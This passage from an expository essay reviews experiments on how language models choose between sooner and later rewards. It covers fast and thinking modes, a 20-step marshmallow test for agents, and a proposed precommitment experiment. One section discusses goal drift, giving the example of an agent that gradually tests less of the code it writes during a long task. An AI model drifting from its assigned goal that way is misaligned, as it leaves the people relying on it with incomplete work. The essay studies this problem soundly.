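This suggests that reasoning helps a model follow an instruction about time. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a model patient, because the same two models also became more impatient when asked to. The planners in the earlier examples had their own discount factors, whereas these models seem to take theirs partly from the prompt. Both models favored earlier payments when the prompt described a disaster with scarce resources, and later payments when it cast them as a finance minister.

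The comparison is also between different models, so the result could be due to their training or their reasoning. Mazyaki and colleagues told the models to think step by step without showing the steps and to return only a number. A model that normally reasons only in its visible answer would have had no room to reason.

Because each model reported only one switching point, the results also cannot show inconsistent choices, such as taking the later payment on question three, refusing it on question four and taking it again on question five. Some models gave the same answer on every trial and others gave widely scattered ones, so the average discount factor for either group may not reflect a preference.

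### A fast mode that waits too long

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) found a model whose quick answers more often passed up an immediate reward. The usual picture of fast and slow systems predicts that a quick answer will take the reward.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, made 1,200 decisions about samples in a simulated laboratory. For each sample, it saw a few noisy measurements and could accept the sample, reject it, or continue by measuring again or adjusting the process. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting earned nothing. Small deductions for the time used don't affect the argument. In every case, too little time remained for further work, so continuing was worth about the same as rejecting. The model had to work this out from the stated cutoff and the duration of each action.

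The researchers could calculate the best decision exactly. They measured the loss from each type of error when the model answered directly and when it could think first:

| Error | Direct: average loss (number of cases) | With thinking: average loss (number of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued when accepting was best | 0.189 (265) | 0.043 (56) |
| Accepted when rejecting was best | 0.078 (94) | 0.005 (13) |
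| Rejected when accepting was best | 0.000 (0) | 0.009 (22) |
| Continued when rejecting was best | under 0.001 (767) | under 0.001 (441) |
| Total | 0.268 | 0.057 |

Without thinking, the model tried to continue in 86% of cases, compared with 41% with thinking. About 70% of its loss came from continuing when it should have accepted a sample immediately. Each of those errors lost it about 0.86 points on average, so most of these samples were very likely to be good.

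Continuing is often sensible when there is time for another measurement, but the fast mode apparently failed to account for there being no time left. The slow mode accepted more good samples because it more often accounted for the fact that waiting would gain nothing. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from these choices that the fast mode is patient and the slow mode impatient. The experiment provides little evidence about how either mode values a delayed reward, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a fast answer must favor the immediate one.

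The effect also varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average loss was 0.062 in its fast mode and 0.047 with thinking. This difference is too small to confirm from the experiment.

Thinking takes time, so an answer may come too late to be useful. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a simpler version with two actions, accept and reject, and a deadline for the answer. If the answer was late, the system rejected the sample. With a 60-second deadline, Haiku earned 0.123 points more per decision when it thought first than when it answered directly. With a 2.1-second deadline, the advantage was 0.005, because almost half of the reasoned answers arrived too late.

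One remedy tested was to request a reasoned answer and a direct answer at the same time, and use the direct one only if the reasoned one didn't arrive by the deadline. Averaged over five deadlines, this earned slightly more than using the better single mode at each deadline, but it cost 1.78 times as much as requesting only the reasoned answer.

In effect, this rule switches from the slow mode to the fast one as time runs short. Switching in that order can produce the usual preference reversal, but it couldn't here because the laboratory decisions offered no choice between sooner and later rewards.

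### Twenty chances to take the marshmallow

All of these experiments test single decisions, but an agent working on a long task may have to turn down the same temptation many times. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* with a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat now or a better reward if they wait.

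At each of 20 steps, a model chose between "I wait" and "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting until the end earned 2 points. The researchers ran this 84,540 times with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3-Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the model's assigned age (child, adult, senior or unstated), how much it was supposed to like sweets, and whether it could see what other agents did. They also either required the model to use a tool for asking itself questions before each choice or let it decide whether to use the tool.

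In 14,025 runs, or about 17%, the model ate the marshmallow. Roughly a third of these runs ended at the very first choice.

The later failures are the more interesting ones, because discounting alone can't explain them. Consider two agents that are just patient enough to wait at the start:

| Steps left | Value of eating now | Value of waiting, exponential, γ = 0.97 | Value of waiting, hyperbolic, k = 0.04 |
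|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.92 |

The marshmallow is always available immediately, so its value stays at 1, while the value of the larger reward rises as it gets closer. An agent with any fixed discount curve that falls with delay should therefore find waiting easier at every step, and if it waits once, it should wait until the end. In an ordinary preference reversal, by contrast, the smaller reward is also delayed at first and becomes tempting as it gets closer.

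About two thirds of the failures came after the agent had waited at least once, so they need another explanation. Random error could account for many of them. If an agent that got past the first step ate the marshmallow by mistake 0.7% of the time at each later step, the overall failure rate would be close to the observed rate.

### What extra deliberation did

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) measured the effect of the deliberation policy in a companion experiment, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, which ran the task 19,200 times with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Compulsory questions raised the odds of eating at any given step by 42% (95% confidence interval 35% to 50%), although the researchers had expected them to help the agents wait.

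For example, an agent with a 1% chance of eating at each of 20 steps has an 18% chance of eating at least once. Raising the odds by 42% at every step increases that to about 25%.

This is evidence against the idea that more deliberation brings more patience, but it doesn't compare thinking with not thinking. The agents wrote down a thought before every choice under both policies, and those with a free choice could still question themselves. Compulsory self-questioning may have had its effect partly by bringing up the marshmallow again at every step. The result also comes from a single model, and at least one other result from the same experiment didn't hold in a larger experiment with eight models. Gemini ate more often when it could see other agents' choices, but across the eight models this made almost no difference.

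The roles had a far bigger effect than the questions. At each step, the odds of eating were about 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. Agents told they craved sweets were much more likely to eat than agents told they felt neutral. When the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings, almost every agent waited until the end. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from models acting out an impatient character, much as Qwen3-8B acted out a recovering addict. An agent playing a greedy child may be following its instructions well when it eats the marshmallow.

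Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the agents' stated reasons for eating into seven categories. Agents that failed early, in steps 0 to 5, most often cited impulse or craving (43%). Those that failed in steps 14 to 19 most often cited a comparison of costs and benefits (42%), followed by tiredness or boredom (20%). Compulsory questions made cost-benefit reasons slightly more common (36% compared with 33%) and cravings slightly less common.

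These reasons come from the text the models wrote and may not have caused the choice. A program doesn't tire of waiting, and the late cost-benefit arguments are particularly doubtful because by then the agent could double its reward by waiting a few more steps.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that explanations with denser reasoning were more often contradictory. They counted words such as "because", "if" and "but" in the explanations of agents that ate the marshmallow. In the quarter with the fewest such words, 0.4% of explanations argued both for waiting and for eating, compared with 1.9% in the quarter with the most. This doesn't show that reasoning makes agents inconsistent. The correlation is very weak (0.04), and the analysis leaves out every agent that waited successfully. The measure is also biased toward this result, because a text that argues for both sides will usually contain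 "but" or "however".

### Preference reversal or goal drift

An agent that waits for 15 steps and then eats the marshmallow might have drifted from its goal. Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal during a long task, whatever the cause. For example, an agent that has to test every piece of code it writes might test less and less as the conversation gets longer, even if testing takes no more effort than before and no reward is any closer.

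Drift and preference reversal can look the same in a record of the agent's actions, but a reversal depends on how far away the rewards are, while drift depends on what has happened since the agent started. The two are fairly easy to separate in a language model because its history is usually text that the experimenter can edit.

Suppose an agent chooses in advance to wait for a reward of 15 rather than take an earlier reward of 10. When the 10 becomes available, the experimenter offers the choice to the original agent and to a fresh copy that gets the same facts and remaining delays but not the earlier conversation.

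| Original agent | Fresh copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 10 | Takes the 10 | Preference reversal |
| Takes the 10 | Waits | Goal drift, or another effect of the history |
| Waits | Takes the 10 | The original is keeping to its earlier plan |
| Waits | Waits | No reversal |

The third row covers agents that carry their original weights forward, like those of Pitis and of Schultheis and colleagues. A language model might behave the same way simply because its earlier decision is still in the conversation and it tends to repeat itself. Researchers need to test both fresh copies and the original, because fresh copies alone would not show this effect and the original alone would not let them distinguish reversal from drift.

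For the marshmallow task, the experimenter could start a new agent at step 15 and tell it that 15 minutes have passed. If new agents rarely eat the marshmallow but agents with 15 steps of conversation often do, the conversation is the cause. If both eat it equally often, random error or the assigned role is a more likely cause.

### An experiment with both modes

None of the discount rates or failure rates in these studies comes from a common-delay test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire always offers the smaller sum today. Mazyaki and colleagues compare instructions, and Barazandeh and colleagues compare the quality of decisions. Tak and colleagues ask suitable questions but average over the delays that matter.

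A direct test would use one model that can answer with or without thinking. Qwen3-8B is a reasonable candidate because its choices responded sensibly to delay in both modes. The model would do a simple task with numbered steps and choose between a reward of 10 after D steps and a reward of 15 after D + 3 steps, with D ranging from 0 to about 10.

Several details would guard against the problems in the earlier experiments:

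- Each pair appears in both orders, with several different labels, so that a preference for the first option can't look like a reversal.
- The experimenter adjusts the larger reward until each mode sometimes waits and sometimes doesn't. If a mode nearly always waits, as both modes did in the investment test, a change in its preferences may not show.
- Every trial lasts the same number of steps whatever the model chooses, as in Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment with pigeons.
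- The experimenter records how much reasoning the model writes. In one of Barazandeh and colleagues' experiments, 96% of the thinking-mode answers that met a 2.1-second deadline contained no reasoning at all.
- Each choice is repeated a few hundred times. With 200 answers, the standard error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a change from 40% to 60%.

If the instructions tell the model to maximize its total points, waiting is the correct answer, and the experiment measures competence. If they don't mention time, the model may treat the question as a quiz about human psychology. Running the test both ways would show how much the result depends on the instructions.

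To test for a handover, the experimenter would choose separately which mode decides in advance and which decides when the 10 is available:

| Mode that decides in advance | Mode that decides when the 10 is available | Meaning of a switch from the 15 to the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | The direct mode reverses by itself |
| Thinking | Thinking | The thinking mode reverses by itself |
| Thinking | Direct | The handover causes a reversal, if neither mode reverses alone |
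| Direct | Thinking | The thinking mode is the more impatient one, if neither mode reverses alone |

The model would make the far choice first, then do some ordinary work, then make the near choice. A fresh copy of the model would serve as a check for goal drift. If the earlier choice is still in the conversation, the model may repeat it to appear consistent, so some runs should remove that choice and keep all the other facts.

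Finally, the experiment should let the model commit in advance. Ten steps before the reward of 10 becomes available, the experimenter could offer to remove it in exchange for reducing the later reward from 15 to 14. If the model discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the 15 is worth 1.07 at that point, the 14 is worth 1.00 and the 10 is worth 0.91. A naive model predicts that it will wait for the 15 anyway, so it would reject the offer. A sophisticated model predicts that it will take the 10, so it would accept. A time-consistent model that prefers the 15 would also reject the offer but, unlike the naive model, would then wait.

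As a control, some trials would deduct the same point for an option that removes nothing, similar to a control Ainslie used with his pigeons. The experimenter would also ask separate copies of the model what they expect to choose later. If only the thinking mode gives up a point to remove the 10, and it correctly predicts that the direct mode would take the 10, it is treating the direct mode as a later self that it can't trust. If the model gives up the point but can't predict the reversal, it may only be imitating advice about self-control from its training data.
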